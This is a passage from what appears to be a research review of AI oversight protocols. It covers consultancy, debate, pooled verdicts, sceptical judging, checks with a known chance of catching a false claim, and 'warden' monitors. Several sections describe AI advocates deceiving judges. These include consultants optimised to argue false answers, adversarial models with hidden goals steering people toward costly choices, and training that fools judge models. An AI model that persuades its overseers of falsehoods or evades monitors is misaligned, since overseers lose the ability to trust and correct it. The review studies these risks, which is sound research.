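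Kenton and colleagues used a broader mix of reading tasks, which may explain why their scores rose with stronger judges while the others stayed flat. One set of questions concerned Wikipedia articles, and a model may know those facts without seeing the article. A stronger judge could score higher in consultancy on such questions because it already knew more. To credit the consultant, we would need to see stronger judges gain more over their unaided accuracy, which a general rise in scores doesn't show.

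On the text-only tasks, the consultant clearly harmed only the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and the strongest, Gemini Pro 1.5, so the consultant's effect didn't steadily improve with judge ability. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the exchanges. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging a copy of itself, so it had little to learn.

A more capable advocate may not help a weaker judge even when the advocate faces an opponent. In an early test on exam questions, Khan and colleagues had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of GPT-4. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone, and they suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit.

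Some evidence supports that suspicion. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. A judge that misses a flaw after hearing about it is unlikely to find one in a consultancy, where no opponent points it out.

Simple attempts to improve judges' accuracy did not work well. Kenton and colleagues asked judges to reason step by step before answering, which either lowered accuracy or made no significant difference. Giving judges six worked examples brought no significant improvement. Kenton and colleagues suspect that reasoning for themselves led weak judges to disregard the stronger model's better reasoning. This explanation fits debate better than consultancy, because disregarding a consultant should help judges on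 tasks where the consultant lowers their accuracy.

Training a judge had more effect. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' debates between people. When the examples gave only the correct verdict, the model became about as accurate as Claude 2.1 without such training. When they also gave a human judge's written reasoning for the model to imitate, its accuracy fell. A model can therefore learn from feedback to judge debates better. It is less clear whether the same training would help with a lone advocate, because a consultancy transcript often lacks the evidence that would expose a false answer.

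### Differences between people

Luck could explain much of the variation in how well Khan and colleagues' 21 human judges resisted incorrect consultants. If every judge had the same 70% chance of rejecting each of the roughly 11 incorrect consultants they faced, their scores would still have a standard deviation of about 14 points, and it would be normal for one of the 21 to score 45% and another above 90%. Chance also produces less variation when accuracy is higher. Judges with an 85% chance of being right about correct consultants would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so chance accounts for some of the extra spread in scores against incorrect consultants.

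A better test would be to check whether the same people resisted incorrect consultants in both the pilots and the main test. If they did, an organization could find good judges by trying candidates out on questions with known answers.

The evidence that training helps comes mostly from comparisons between experiments. Judges who had practised with feedback discriminated much better than untrained people, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Khan and colleagues trained everyone they tested, so their experiment can't show how much the training contributed.

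### Pooling several verdicts

An organization that can't find or train better judges could combine the verdicts of several ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues tested this with human judges, using the four to eight verdicts they collected for each question under each protocol. Pooling raised accuracy in every protocol, by up to 10 points. The best methods gave more weight to confident judges, and with six votes they raised accuracy in debates to as high as 98%.

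Khan and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times, with some randomness in its answers, and took the majority verdict. In debates, three votes raised accuracy by about 4 points, and further votes added nothing. In consultancies, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. They treat this drop as more evidence that stronger judges do worse in consultancy, but a change that small over 400 questions may be noise.

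Voting corrects mistakes that differ from one vote to the next. A judge that misreads a transcript once but reads it correctly twice still reaches the right majority answer, but voting doesn't help when a consultant's argument for the wrong answer convinces it nearly every time. GPT-4-Turbo's errors in debates were partly random, while its errors in consultancies were mostly the same each time. Different people are less likely to share a mistake than one model voting repeatedly is to repeat one, because they bring different knowledge and suspicions.

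If three people are each right 78% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority is right 88% of the time. With five people it is right 93% of the time, 15 points more than one person alone. The actual gains stopped at about 10 points, so people probably made some of the same mistakes, perhaps because certain questions were hard for everyone.

The comparison between people and the model is not entirely fair. Khan and colleagues generated a new transcript for each human judge and chose the consultant's side at random, so the people whose verdicts they pooled had often, as a group, heard the case for both answers, much as a debate judge does. GPT-4-Turbo's repeated votes all came from one transcript in which the consultant defended one answer. The model's accuracy was also so close to chance that pooling its votes would have helped little even if its mistakes had been independent.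 The majority of three independent votes, each with a 54% chance of being right, is right only 56% of the time.

A supervisor with one AI and one argument would have to pool the judgments of people who had all heard the same side. Majority voting pushes each following rate away from 50%, so a group rejects a false argument more often than a single judge does if most people reject it, but less often if most people believe it. The table shows the expected results if three judges decided independently about the same consultant. The first two rows use following rates from real experiments, and the last uses the invented model judge that follows every correct consultant and 92% of incorrect ones.

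| Judges | Follow correct: one judge, then three | Follow incorrect: one judge, then three | Accuracy: one judge, then three |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, stories, GPT-4 | 74%, 83% | 13%, 5% | 80%, 89% |
| People, COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 84%, 93% | 63%, 69% | 61%, 62% |
| Invented model judge | 100%, 100% | 92%, 98% | 54%, 51% |

For the COVID-19 claims, pooling would raise accuracy by about a point but make people more likely to accept a false answer. Pooling is therefore safe only if the judges make independent mistakes and each judge rejects false arguments more often than not.

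### Newer judges that check the answer

Elasky and Nakasako tested newer models on programming tasks and on ARC-AGI, puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged answers from the larger GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged answers from Qwen3-8B. The advocates chose their own answers, as in open consultancy, and the judge could reject every answer it saw.

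GPT-5-nano correctly judged 78.0% of the ARC-AGI answers when a single consultant argued for its solution. GPT-5-mini solved slightly under half of these puzzles, so a judge that rejected every answer would have scored only about 54%. GPT-5-nano's higher score shows that it could tell many right answers from wrong ones.

Elasky and Nakasako also showed judges the proposed answers without any of the speeches, and accuracy stayed the same or improved in nearly every condition. They conclude that any improvement over the judge answering alone came from seeing a stronger model's answer rather than from the arguments. Judges on these tasks can check an answer themselves by inspecting a program or testing a puzzle solution against the examples, whereas judges answering questions about a story they have not read cannot.

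The speeches did some harm on the programming tasks. In one version, GPT-5-nano saw solutions from two consultants who did not respond to each other. It accepted 30% of wrong solutions without the speeches and 39% with them. Still, adding the speeches changed only 4.6% of its verdicts.

Elasky and Nakasako argue that the judge's ability is the main obstacle. Their results fit that view, but they paired each advocate with only one judge, so they can't show that a better judge would have gained more from the same arguments.

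A faulty benchmark can make a judge look worse than it is. Of the 1,140 original programming tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing the tasks raised judges' accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than most differences between judges or protocols in this field.

### The judge's ability or its lead over the advocate

A judge's success may depend on its own ability or on its ability relative to the AI it is judging. The two usually change together, since a stronger judge is also stronger relative to the same advocate. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate them by pairing two small models with eight judges of different sizes and families.

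In the experiment, the small models wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and training rewarded them when a judge rated a solution as correct. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the right answer, and it asked no questions. This was not a consultancy, but a written solution resembles a consultant's argument because training can make it more convincing without making it more correct.

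Before training, Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted. These are the results for the smaller of the two models, which has half a billion parameters:

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted before training | Wrong solutions accepted late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
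| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 45% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 43% | 99% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 27% | 89% |

The larger judge in each family did better both before and after training. Every judge began by accepting 80% of correct solutions, and the gap between that rate and its acceptance rate for wrong solutions was 35 points for the smallest Qwen judge and 64 for the largest. This is much clearer evidence that ability helps than the reading task provided, where consultancy scores were flat. However, the judges here could check every step of the arithmetic. Size was also an imperfect guide to ability, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters accepted from 47% to 89% of wrong solutions late in training.

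To test whether the judge's lead mattered more, Wang compared two pairings chosen in advance. One judge had 3 billion parameters and was 6.3 times the size of the model in training. The other was more capable, with 7 billion parameters, but was only 4.9 times the size of the model in training. Training fooled the smaller judge about 3.5 times sooner. If a wider lead protected the judge, the smaller one should have held out at least as long as the larger one.

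Across all 12 pairings, the judge's ability to tell right from wrong solutions was a better predictor of how badly training fooled it than its lead over the model in training. With so few pairings, though, the difference could be due to chance. In 11 of the pairings the judge was at least as large as the model in training, and in the other the two solved problems about equally well. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges facing a much more capable AI, which is the main concern of scalable oversight.

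### Whether skill has turned a loss into a gain

Skill can raise a judge's accuracy in consultancy without making the consultant helpful, because it usually raises unaided accuracy too. By the break-even rule, if skill raises unaided accuracy by 10 points, discrimination must rise by more than 20 points for the consultant's effect to improve. Suppose a weak judge with 10 points of discrimination scores 60% alone and 55% with a consultant, while a stronger judge with 40 points of discrimination scores 75% alone and 70% with a consultant. The stronger judge is 15 points more accurate in consultancy, but the consultant lowers both judges' accuracy by 5 points.

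None of these experiments shows a consultant lowering weaker judges' accuracy but raising that of stronger judges. On Khan and colleagues' stories, the consultant already helped the model judges, so there was no loss to reverse. On Kenton and colleagues' text-only tasks, the strongest and weakest judges both lost accuracy, and the results for the two in between are inconclusive. Claude Sonnet 4, a more recent judge than any of these, also lost accuracy.

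The closest thing to such a reversal among people is that trained story judges gained from a consultant, while untrained people judging claims about COVID-19 did not. But the two groups differed in more than training. To settle the matter, researchers would need to find questions on which a consultant harms weak judges, then give the same questions and consultant to stronger judges and let them ask their own questions.

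## Whether scepticism restores accuracy

If skill doesn't reliably turn a harmful consultant into a helpful one, a judge could try believing consultants less. At the limit, it could ignore the consultant and give the answer it would have given alone. It would then score its unaided accuracy, so on this argument no judge need ever do worse with a consultant than without one.

The argument assumes that the judge knows roughly how often consultants are wrong, because most judges should not ignore a consultant that is right 88% of the time. It also assumes that the judge can recover its own first opinion after hearing the case for one side.

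A judge that ignores consultants still agrees with many of them by coincidence. If its unaided accuracy is *u*, it agrees with correct consultants in a share *u* of cases and with incorrect ones in a share 1 − *u*. Its discrimination, the difference between these shares, is 2*u* − 1. This is exactly the break-even level, so the judge neither loses nor gains accuracy from the consultants.

### Testing the two premises

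In the COVID-19 experiment from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, people's first answers were usually right, so a consultant that contradicted them was usually wrong. It was correct in 83 of 223 such sessions (37%). People still switched to the consultant's answer in 133 of these sessions, and the new answer was right in 62. In the 90 sessions where they kept their first answer, they were right 69 times.

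The judges in Michael and colleagues' study had a better chance to learn the odds, since they saw the correct answer after every session and took turns as consultants. They ended up siding with human consultants in about 64% of sessions and with GPT-4 in 44%. Both figures are closer to 50% than the 73% in the COVID-19 experiment, though the task and the consultants differed too.

A model told that the consultant may be wrong may not act on the warning. Kenton and colleagues put this warning in their judges' prompt, and some judges still did worse than they would have alone. In the experiment by Sudhir and colleagues, GPT-4o mini would have gained more than 20 percentage points by ignoring the consultant.

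The second premise holds more easily for models than for people. A developer can ask the same model the question in a new conversation, without the argument. People can't forget an argument at will, but they can write down their answer before hearing it.

People in the COVID-19 experiment recorded their first answers, but their accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 58.7% when the consultant contradicted them. When it agreed with them, their accuracy barely changed, from 60.0% to 61.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 also gave an answer before its consultancies, and its accuracy still fell by about 8 points.

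Both premises can therefore be true and the judge can still lose accuracy, because once persuaded, it no longer thinks its first opinion is better. To avoid this, it would have to commit in advance to ignoring the consultant, but then it could miss out on a gain in accuracy. The people who judged stories for Khan and colleagues would have given up about 18 points. To choose sensibly, an organization would have to test its judges on questions with known answers, both alone and with a consultant.

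### Scepticism and discrimination as two numbers

Most judges who become more sceptical will demand a more convincing argument before they agree with a consultant, rather than ignore consultants altogether. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, gives a way to estimate how much this would improve their accuracy.

Suppose each argument leaves the judge with an impression of how convincing it was. Correct consultants make a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The judge follows a consultant whenever the impression exceeds some threshold. If both groups of impressions form bell curves of equal width, two numbers describe the judge:

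separation = *z*(*c*) − *z*(*f*)

threshold = −(*z*(*c*) + *z*(*f*)) / 2

As before, *c* and *f* are the two following rates, and *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Separation is the distance between the two bell curves. A threshold of zero lies midway between them, and a negative threshold means the judge believes too easily.

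The following rates of 84% and 63% from the COVID-19 experiment give a separation of about 0.67 and a threshold of about −0.66. The table shows what would happen if people kept the same separation but changed their threshold:

| Threshold | Follows correct | Follows incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.66 (as observed) | 84% | 63% | 61% |
| 0 (best) | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| +0.66 | 37% | 16% | 61% |
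| +1.50 | 12% | 3% | 54% |

Observed accuracy was 60.0% rather than 61% because slightly more than half of the consultants happened to be incorrect. A perfectly placed threshold would have raised it to about 63%, barely above the 61.4% that people scored unaided. If people had been as suspicious as they were trusting, they would have been no more accurate.

The same calculation for other groups of human judges also leaves little for scepticism to add:

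| Human judges | Separation | Threshold | Accuracy at that threshold | Accuracy at the best threshold | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 0.52 | −0.83 | 57% | 60% | 63% |
| COVID-19 claims, doubters | 0.83 | −0.49 | 64% | 66% | 59% |
| Stories, skilled people as consultants | 1.43 | −0.46 | 74% | 76% | About 50% |
| Stories, GPT-4 as consultant | 1.77 | +0.24 | 80% | 81% | About 50% |

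Moving the threshold would raise any group's accuracy by at most about 3 points. The large differences between groups come from separation, which scepticism doesn't change. Even with the best threshold, people with mainstream views would be less accurate than they were unaided. Their impressions after hearing the consultant seem to have been less accurate than their first answers, so they would have done better to ignore the consultant than to doubt it.

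These figures are illustrative and depend on several assumptions. If the sessions are independent, a rough 95% interval for the separation of 0.67 is 0.41 to 0.93, which gives a best possible accuracy of 58% to 68%. Pooling people with different thresholds also makes the separation look smaller than it is for each person. The bell curves may also have the wrong shape. For example, if the only clue is that incorrect consultants occasionally reveal that they are wrong, the best policy is to believe every consultant who doesn't, which means believing most of them.

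Scepticism could help much more if a judge believed nearly everything. Two hypothetical judges could each score 54%, like the models in Khan and colleagues' main test, but differ in how often they believe the consultant. If one follows 98% of correct consultants and 90% of incorrect ones, a stricter threshold for believing them would raise its accuracy to about 65%. If the other follows 54% and 46%, its threshold is already ideal. We can't tell from a score of 54% alone whether a model judge needs to be warier or needs to read the evidence better.

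### Questioning the consultant

Asking more questions could help a judge tell correct consultants from incorrect ones by drawing out evidence, or it could just make the judge warier. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds on 400 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo questioning the consultant. Model judges became more accurate as the rounds went on, but correct and incorrect consultants both became less persuasive, so the judges followed the consultant's advice less often.

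Since accuracy rose, the following rate must have fallen further for incorrect consultants than for correct ones, which means discrimination improved. Scepticism alone could still explain this. In the first two rows of the threshold table, discrimination rises from 21 to 26 points although the judge gets no better at telling the arguments apart. Khan and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, suggesting that further questions make the judge less sycophantic towards the consultant. They show the two following rates only in a chart, so it is unclear from the text whether the judge also got better at telling the arguments apart.

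Kenton and colleagues found that the number of rounds made no significant difference. They describe this as consistent with the earlier work on stories, but the two agree only on debate, where extra rounds did not help Khan and colleagues' judges either. Questioning was also associated with much lower accuracy in Sudhir and colleagues' experiment, so it is not a dependable remedy for model judges.

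Human judges in Khan and colleagues' study were not measurably better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when they asked the questions themselves, and a survey during the pilots suggests a reason. Of the 16 judges who replied, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. A question helps such a judge mainly by producing a new quotation, and a consultant arguing for a wrong answer has an incentive to withhold any quotation that would reveal the error.

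Judges who can question for as long as they like still make mistakes. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, a judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 points for each extra round. For a judge who gave that answer 70%, another round improved the score only if it raised the probability above about 72.5%. Judges spent longer on consultancies than on debates, which averaged only 68% of the length, yet they were less accurate in consultancies when the advocates were people.

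### Reasoning step by step and answering first

Step-by-step reasoning did not make Kenton and colleagues' model judges better at telling correct consultants from incorrect ones. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges disregarded the consultant's reasoning in favour of their own. If so, the rate at which judges followed the consultant should have moved towards *u* for correct consultants and 1 − *u* for incorrect ones, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this. It might work better to have the model reason about the question before it sees the argument, so that the argument cannot steer the reasoning.

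Recording an answer first gives people a similar chance to think independently. People did this in the COVID-19 experiment, the Prolific experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and the study by Recchia and colleagues, and they still followed many incorrect consultants. None of these studies had a comparison group that skipped the step, so the results cannot show whether it improved discrimination or lowered the following rate.

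Some evidence comes from outside consultancy. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that cognitive forcing, or designing an interface so that people have to think before accepting an AI's advice, reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did. People who overrely less follow wrong advice less often, but they get better at telling right advice from wrong only if they still follow right advice nearly as much.

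A recorded answer also does not protect people when it is wrong and the consultant agrees with it. That happened in about half of the COVID-19 sessions where people ended up agreeing with an incorrect consultant.

### An adviser that watches the conversation

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) relied on a second AI, rather than the judge's own suspicion, to detect manipulation. This "warden" reads the conversation and privately advises the person only if it finds signs of manipulation. It cannot block or rewrite messages, or see the first AI's private reasoning.

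They tested it with 120 people from Prolific, each of whom made four decisions after talking to an AI: which candidate to hire, how much access to give a coding assistant, which business plan to present and which fund to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with a high broker's fee. In the other two, it gave honest help. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was the adversary, and the less capable Gemini 2.5 Flash was the warden.

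The adversary got its way 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The fall was between 38 and 45 percentage points in three of the scenarios, but only 19 in the hiring scenario, where it was not statistically significant. When the AI was honest, people made the right decision 8.6 points less often with a warden present.

The warden experiment resembles an assigned consultancy in which half of the advocates mislead. People followed misleading advice 35.0 points less often and honest advice 8.6 points less often, so discrimination rose by about 26 points. Separation must have improved too, unless people had already been following the honest AI more than about 98% of the time. Of these interventions, the warden most clearly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad, though they also became somewhat more reluctant to follow either.

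The causes of that reluctance varied by scenario. In the hiring conversations, the warden often mistook an honest discussion of a candidate's strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the fund choice, the warden treated honest advice about expected returns as possible manipulation and reinforced some people's existing fear of the worst case. Reluctance did less harm in the file-access scenario, because people usually offered the assistant specific files instead of refusing outright. With the business plans, people who had an honest AI chose the better plan more often when the warden was present.

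Wachowiak and colleagues also ran the experiment with language models in place of people, using 14 scenarios and seven families of models. Within each family, the strongest model was the adversary and the weakest was its target. After statistical adjustment for differences between scenarios and models, the results were:

| | Right decision with an honest AI | Adversary succeeds | Separation | Threshold |
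|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warden | 93.0% | 32.2% | 1.94 | −0.51 |
| Warden | 82.3% | 7.4% | 2.37 | +0.26 |

If half of the advisers were adversaries, the share of good outcomes would rise from about 80% to 87%. Without better separation, even a perfectly placed threshold would have reached only 83%, so scepticism would account for less than half of the gain. The unadjusted gain, with the same mix of advisers, is just under 4 points, because the adversary's success fell from 34.7% to 12.3% but honest advisers' success also fell by 14.8 points.

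The 65.4% and 34.7% figures come from different scenarios and models, so they don't show that models resist manipulation twice as well as people. When Wachowiak and colleagues reran the four human scenarios with models as targets, in three of them the adversary succeeded about as often as it had against people when there was no warden. The larger difference was that models heeded the warden's warnings about adversaries much more closely than people did, so simulated users are a poor guide to how much a warden would help a person.

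Even a warden no stronger than the target cut the adversary's success to 13.5%, and one as strong as the adversary cut it to 10.8%. But the people and models in these scenarios usually had access to the relevant facts, such as the candidates' profiles or the funds' payoffs. A warden that could read only the conversation would be less effective when the story was hidden, because it couldn't identify the passages the consultant had left out.

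### Warnings without an adviser

Wachowiak and colleagues gave some model targets a prompt that told them to watch for urgency, claims of authority, guilt, flattery and pressure, and to push back or decline if they noticed any. This warning takes far fewer resources than a warden and was competitive with the wardens, though several of them did better. In another test, the adversary's success rate was 23 points higher when the warden could report only that the conversation was risky than when it could write full messages.

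The explanations therefore went beyond the general warning of a bare alarm by identifying the particular claim or request that deserved doubt. Wachowiak and colleagues did not test the sceptical prompt or the bare alarm on people, so their human participants may have responded to the content of the warden's advice, to the alerts themselves or merely to the warden's presence.

The sceptical prompt would probably be less useful against the consultants in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Two language models labelled the persuasion strategies in the transcripts, and strategies such as building rapport or encouraging empathy were rare. Correct and incorrect consultants also argued in similar ways. For judges with mainstream views, the labelling models found conflicting evidence in 56% of correct consultants' cases and 48% of incorrect consultants' cases. A judge that looked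 for emotional pressure would have found little in either kind of case, and a general instruction to distrust would have made the judge follow both correct and incorrect consultants less often.

An instruction helps judges tell true arguments from false ones when it names a clue that differs between them. Khan and colleagues gave their model judges a fuller explanation of quotation tags, but this helped only while the tags were a reliable sign of the truth. When the researchers altered correct debaters' tags, the judges turned against those debaters too.

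### Checks with a known chance of catching a false claim

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing a human judge's impression with a series of checks. The AI makes a claim, and the judge repeatedly chooses a detail and tests it. The judge accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails. The judge also rejects the claim after reaching the round limit without enough evidence.

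For this to work, each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the AI responds. Freivalds' check, for example, tests whether two large tables of numbers were multiplied correctly. It multiplies the tables by a random list of numbers instead of redoing the whole calculation, and a wrong result passes at most half the time.

Suppose a person carries out each such check correctly 97% of the time, and the AI always supplies what the person asks for. A true claim then passes a single check 97% of the time, while a false one passes at most 51.5% of the time, counting the person's own mistakes. If the outcomes are independent and the claim must pass every check, the rates are:

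| Checks required | True claim accepted | False claim accepted, at most | Accuracy if half are true, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% | 73% |
| 3 | 91% | 14% | 89% |
| 5 | 86% | 4% | 91% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.1% | 87% |

The first few checks greatly improve discrimination because they stop far more false claims than true ones. Beyond about five, each further check mostly rejects true claims. Zhang and colleagues prove general versions of both results that don't require the rounds to be independent, so the person can choose each question based on the AI's previous answers.

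The guarantee depends on how likely each check is to expose a false answer. If a conference schedule breaks just one of its 20 requirements, checking one at random has only a 5% chance of finding the fault. The organizer would need 59 such checks to bring the chance of accepting the schedule below 5%, so checking all 20 requirements would be better. Questions about a hidden story are harder still, because neither verifying a quotation nor asking for contrary evidence has a known chance of exposing a false answer.

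Zhang and colleagues had no human participants, so they could not measure how reliably people carry out checks. In their simulations with language models in both roles, answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two stress tests, the verifier also rejected most of the deliberately wrong answers. This shows that it usually did not follow incorrect consultants, but not, by itself, that it could reliably tell them from correct ones. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each person judged a single step of an argument. People caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

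## What happens as the advocate becomes more persuasive

A judge that keeps the same standard of proof will agree with more consultants if their arguments become more convincing. Its accuracy falls if the incorrect consultants gain more from this than the correct ones. Khan and colleagues tested this by building a range of consultants and having GPT-4-Turbo judge them all.

Two methods made consultants more persuasive. The first was best-of-N sampling, as in the main test, with different numbers of versions (N) to choose from. In the second, critique-and-refinement, a model wrote several critiques of a draft, GPT-4-Turbo picked the most helpful one, and the consultant used it to revise the draft.

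As N increased, consultants arguing for incorrect answers gained more persuasiveness than those arguing for correct ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Across the larger set of consultants, the judge was also less accurate with those that won more often. In debates, the same methods raised accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo stopped becoming more persuasive after 16 versions, but the test with 32 versions also used more random sampling, which may have hidden a further gain.

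### Why accuracy must end at 50%

A consultant that always wins leaves its judge right half the time, because half its answers are wrong. The cap on accuracy at very high win rates, shown earlier, has a general form. Let *w* be the average following rate, (*c* + *f*) / 2. For a given *w*, accuracy is highest when the judge follows every correct consultant, so that *c* is 100% and *f* is 2*w* − 1. For any *w* of at least 50%, this gives

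accuracy ≤ 150% − *w*

A judge that follows consultants 80% of the time can be right in at most 70% of cases, and a judge that follows them 90% of the time can be right in at most 60%. Khan and colleagues added an end point of 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate when they fitted their trend line, so part of the line's slope comes from arithmetic rather than measurement.

At lower win rates, the limit allows accuracy to rise as the consultant wins more often. For example, if *c* rose from 60% to 90% while *f* rose only from 50% to 60%, the consultant's win rate would rise by 20 percentage points and the judge's accuracy would rise from 55% to 65%.

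GPT-4-Turbo seems to have deferred to persuasive advocates much more than people did. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) note in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that it agreed with Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants over 90% of the time. If that includes the consultant in the main test, where model judges scored 54%, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with that consultant at least 94% of the time when it argued for the correct answer and at least 86% of the time when it argued for the incorrect one. People scored 78% against the same consultant, so they must have rejected at least 56% of its incorrect answers and agreed with it at most 72% of the time overall.

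A higher threshold for following the advocate would have closed only part of the gap. Given the model's following rates of 94% and 86%, the best possible threshold would have raised its accuracy to about 59%.

### Why incorrect consultants gained more

Khan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models. They argue that RLHF leaves a model good at arguing for correct answers and poor at arguing for wrong ones, so it has more room to improve when arguing for wrong answers, and that selection lets it explore deceptive approaches. GPT-4-Turbo's ratings of how persuasive debaters' arguments were fit this account. Across the 16 versions of each argument, the ratings varied much more for wrong answers, so there were more weak arguments to discard during selection.

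*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports that, in debates on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when defending positions they already held, but their arguments against their own beliefs got higher quality ratings in side-by-side comparisons.

There is also a simpler explanation, which does not require selection to favour falsehoods. A judge that already follows most correct consultants has few left to be won over, while many incorrect ones can still gain. The table shows an invented judge under the bell-curve model used earlier for scepticism. The separation stays at 0.94, and every argument, true or false, becomes more convincing by the same amount:

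| Average following rate | Follows correct | Follows incorrect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 53% | 19% | 67% |
| 50% | 68% | 32% | 68% |
| 67% | 83% | 51% | 66% |
| 82% | 93% | 70% | 61% |
| 91% | 98% | 85% | 56% |

As consultants become more persuasive, this judge's accuracy hardly falls until the judge follows them about two-thirds of the time, and then it drops quickly. Between the third and last rows, correct consultants gain 15 points and incorrect ones gain 34, although selection has helped both equally.

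The debate results make the simpler explanation more plausible. When GPT-4-Turbo chose a debater's arguments, it saw each one beside a stock reply from the other side, so it chose almost as it did for a consultant. Yet stricter selection made debate judges more accurate. If selection mainly found better lies, it should have made them less accurate too. An equal boost to both sides would roughly cancel out in a debate, where the judge compares the two, but not in a consultancy, where the judge must decide whether one argument is convincing enough. But debaters also answered each other in later rounds, so selection was not the only influence on the results.

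### Whether people follow the same curve

Khan and colleagues did not test the full range of consultants with human judges. Their closest test was the smaller one described earlier, in which two weaker advocates, based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, did about equally well with people even though model judges rated them very differently.

Those ratings imply that a model judge would pick GPT-4-Turbo over Claude 2.1 in about 59% of debates, and Claude 2.1 over GPT-3.5 in about 69%. As consultants, both weaker models persuaded people much less than GPT-4-Turbo did. People and model judges agreed that GPT-4-Turbo was the strongest advocate but disagreed about the difference between the other two.

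The test covered only 32 questions and 519 judgements. If half the judgements were consultancies, each weaker consultant had about 130, too few to rule out a difference of around 12 points in win rate. The main text also reports only the consultants' persuasiveness, so it doesn't show whether people became less accurate as the consultant improved.

Quotations may explain part of the disagreement, since most human judges said they relied on them. In debates, GPT-4-Turbo used mostly verified quotations, while the other two models invented more of theirs. A person who discounts invented quotations might see little difference between two advocates that invent quotations, even if a model judge prefers one's writing.

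An advocate optimized against a model may therefore lose some of its advantage with a human judge. People in the main test faced arguments not optimized for people, so their 78% may overstate how well they would do against an advocate designed to persuade them.

### A quiz with truthful and deceptive persuaders

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing the curve on people, because it measured accuracy with two persuaders of different strength. Participants answered ten two-option questions, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts, and earned money for right answers. Some answered alone. Others chatted with either a person, who earned money for persuading them, or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer, as in assigned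 consultancy. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not help.

| Persuader | Accuracy, truthful persuasion | Accuracy, deceptive persuasion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Human persuaders helped participants as much as they harmed them, so on average they made no difference. Claude had larger effects in both directions, but the harm grew more than the help. Participants chose Claude's side 67.5% of the time and a human persuader's side 59.9% of the time. Claude's advantage over human persuaders was 3.5 points when it argued for the truth and 10.3 points when it argued for a falsehood. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern with model judges.

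People were slightly less accurate with Claude than with a human persuader, but the size of the difference is uncertain. The averages in the table put it at only about 1.5 points, which chance could produce. The published figures for how often people followed each persuader imply slightly higher accuracy, 71% with Claude and 75% with a person. The two sets of figures should agree on questions with two options, and it is unclear why they don't. Only the table's averages put accuracy with Claude below that of people who answered alone.

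A follow-up with DeepSeek v3, which replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories, found a clearer loss of accuracy. People scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% with truthful persuasion and 57.8% with deceptive persuasion. The average with a persuader is 70.7%, 4.6 points lower than the score alone. On the question types common to both studies, DeepSeek was not significantly more persuasive than human persuaders overall, but it was when it argued for falsehoods.

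Participants also became harder to mislead as the quiz went on. When Claude argued for the wrong answer, the share who followed it fell by about 1.6 points per question, or roughly 14 points between the first question and the last. When it argued for the right answer, the fall was less than a third as large and not statistically significant. Growing wariness could explain part of the difference, because when a judge that already follows most correct advocates becomes stricter, it loses more wrong agreements than right ones. Human persuaders' success did not change over the course of the quiz.

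Liu and colleagues also looked for features of the writing that might explain Claude's advantage. Claude used more words of extreme certainty than people did, such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of these words won more often. Claude also hedged less, but hedging did not predict success. The study did not vary the wording experimentally, so the words of certainty may only accompany whatever else made Claude convincing.

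### Consultants trained to persuade a model

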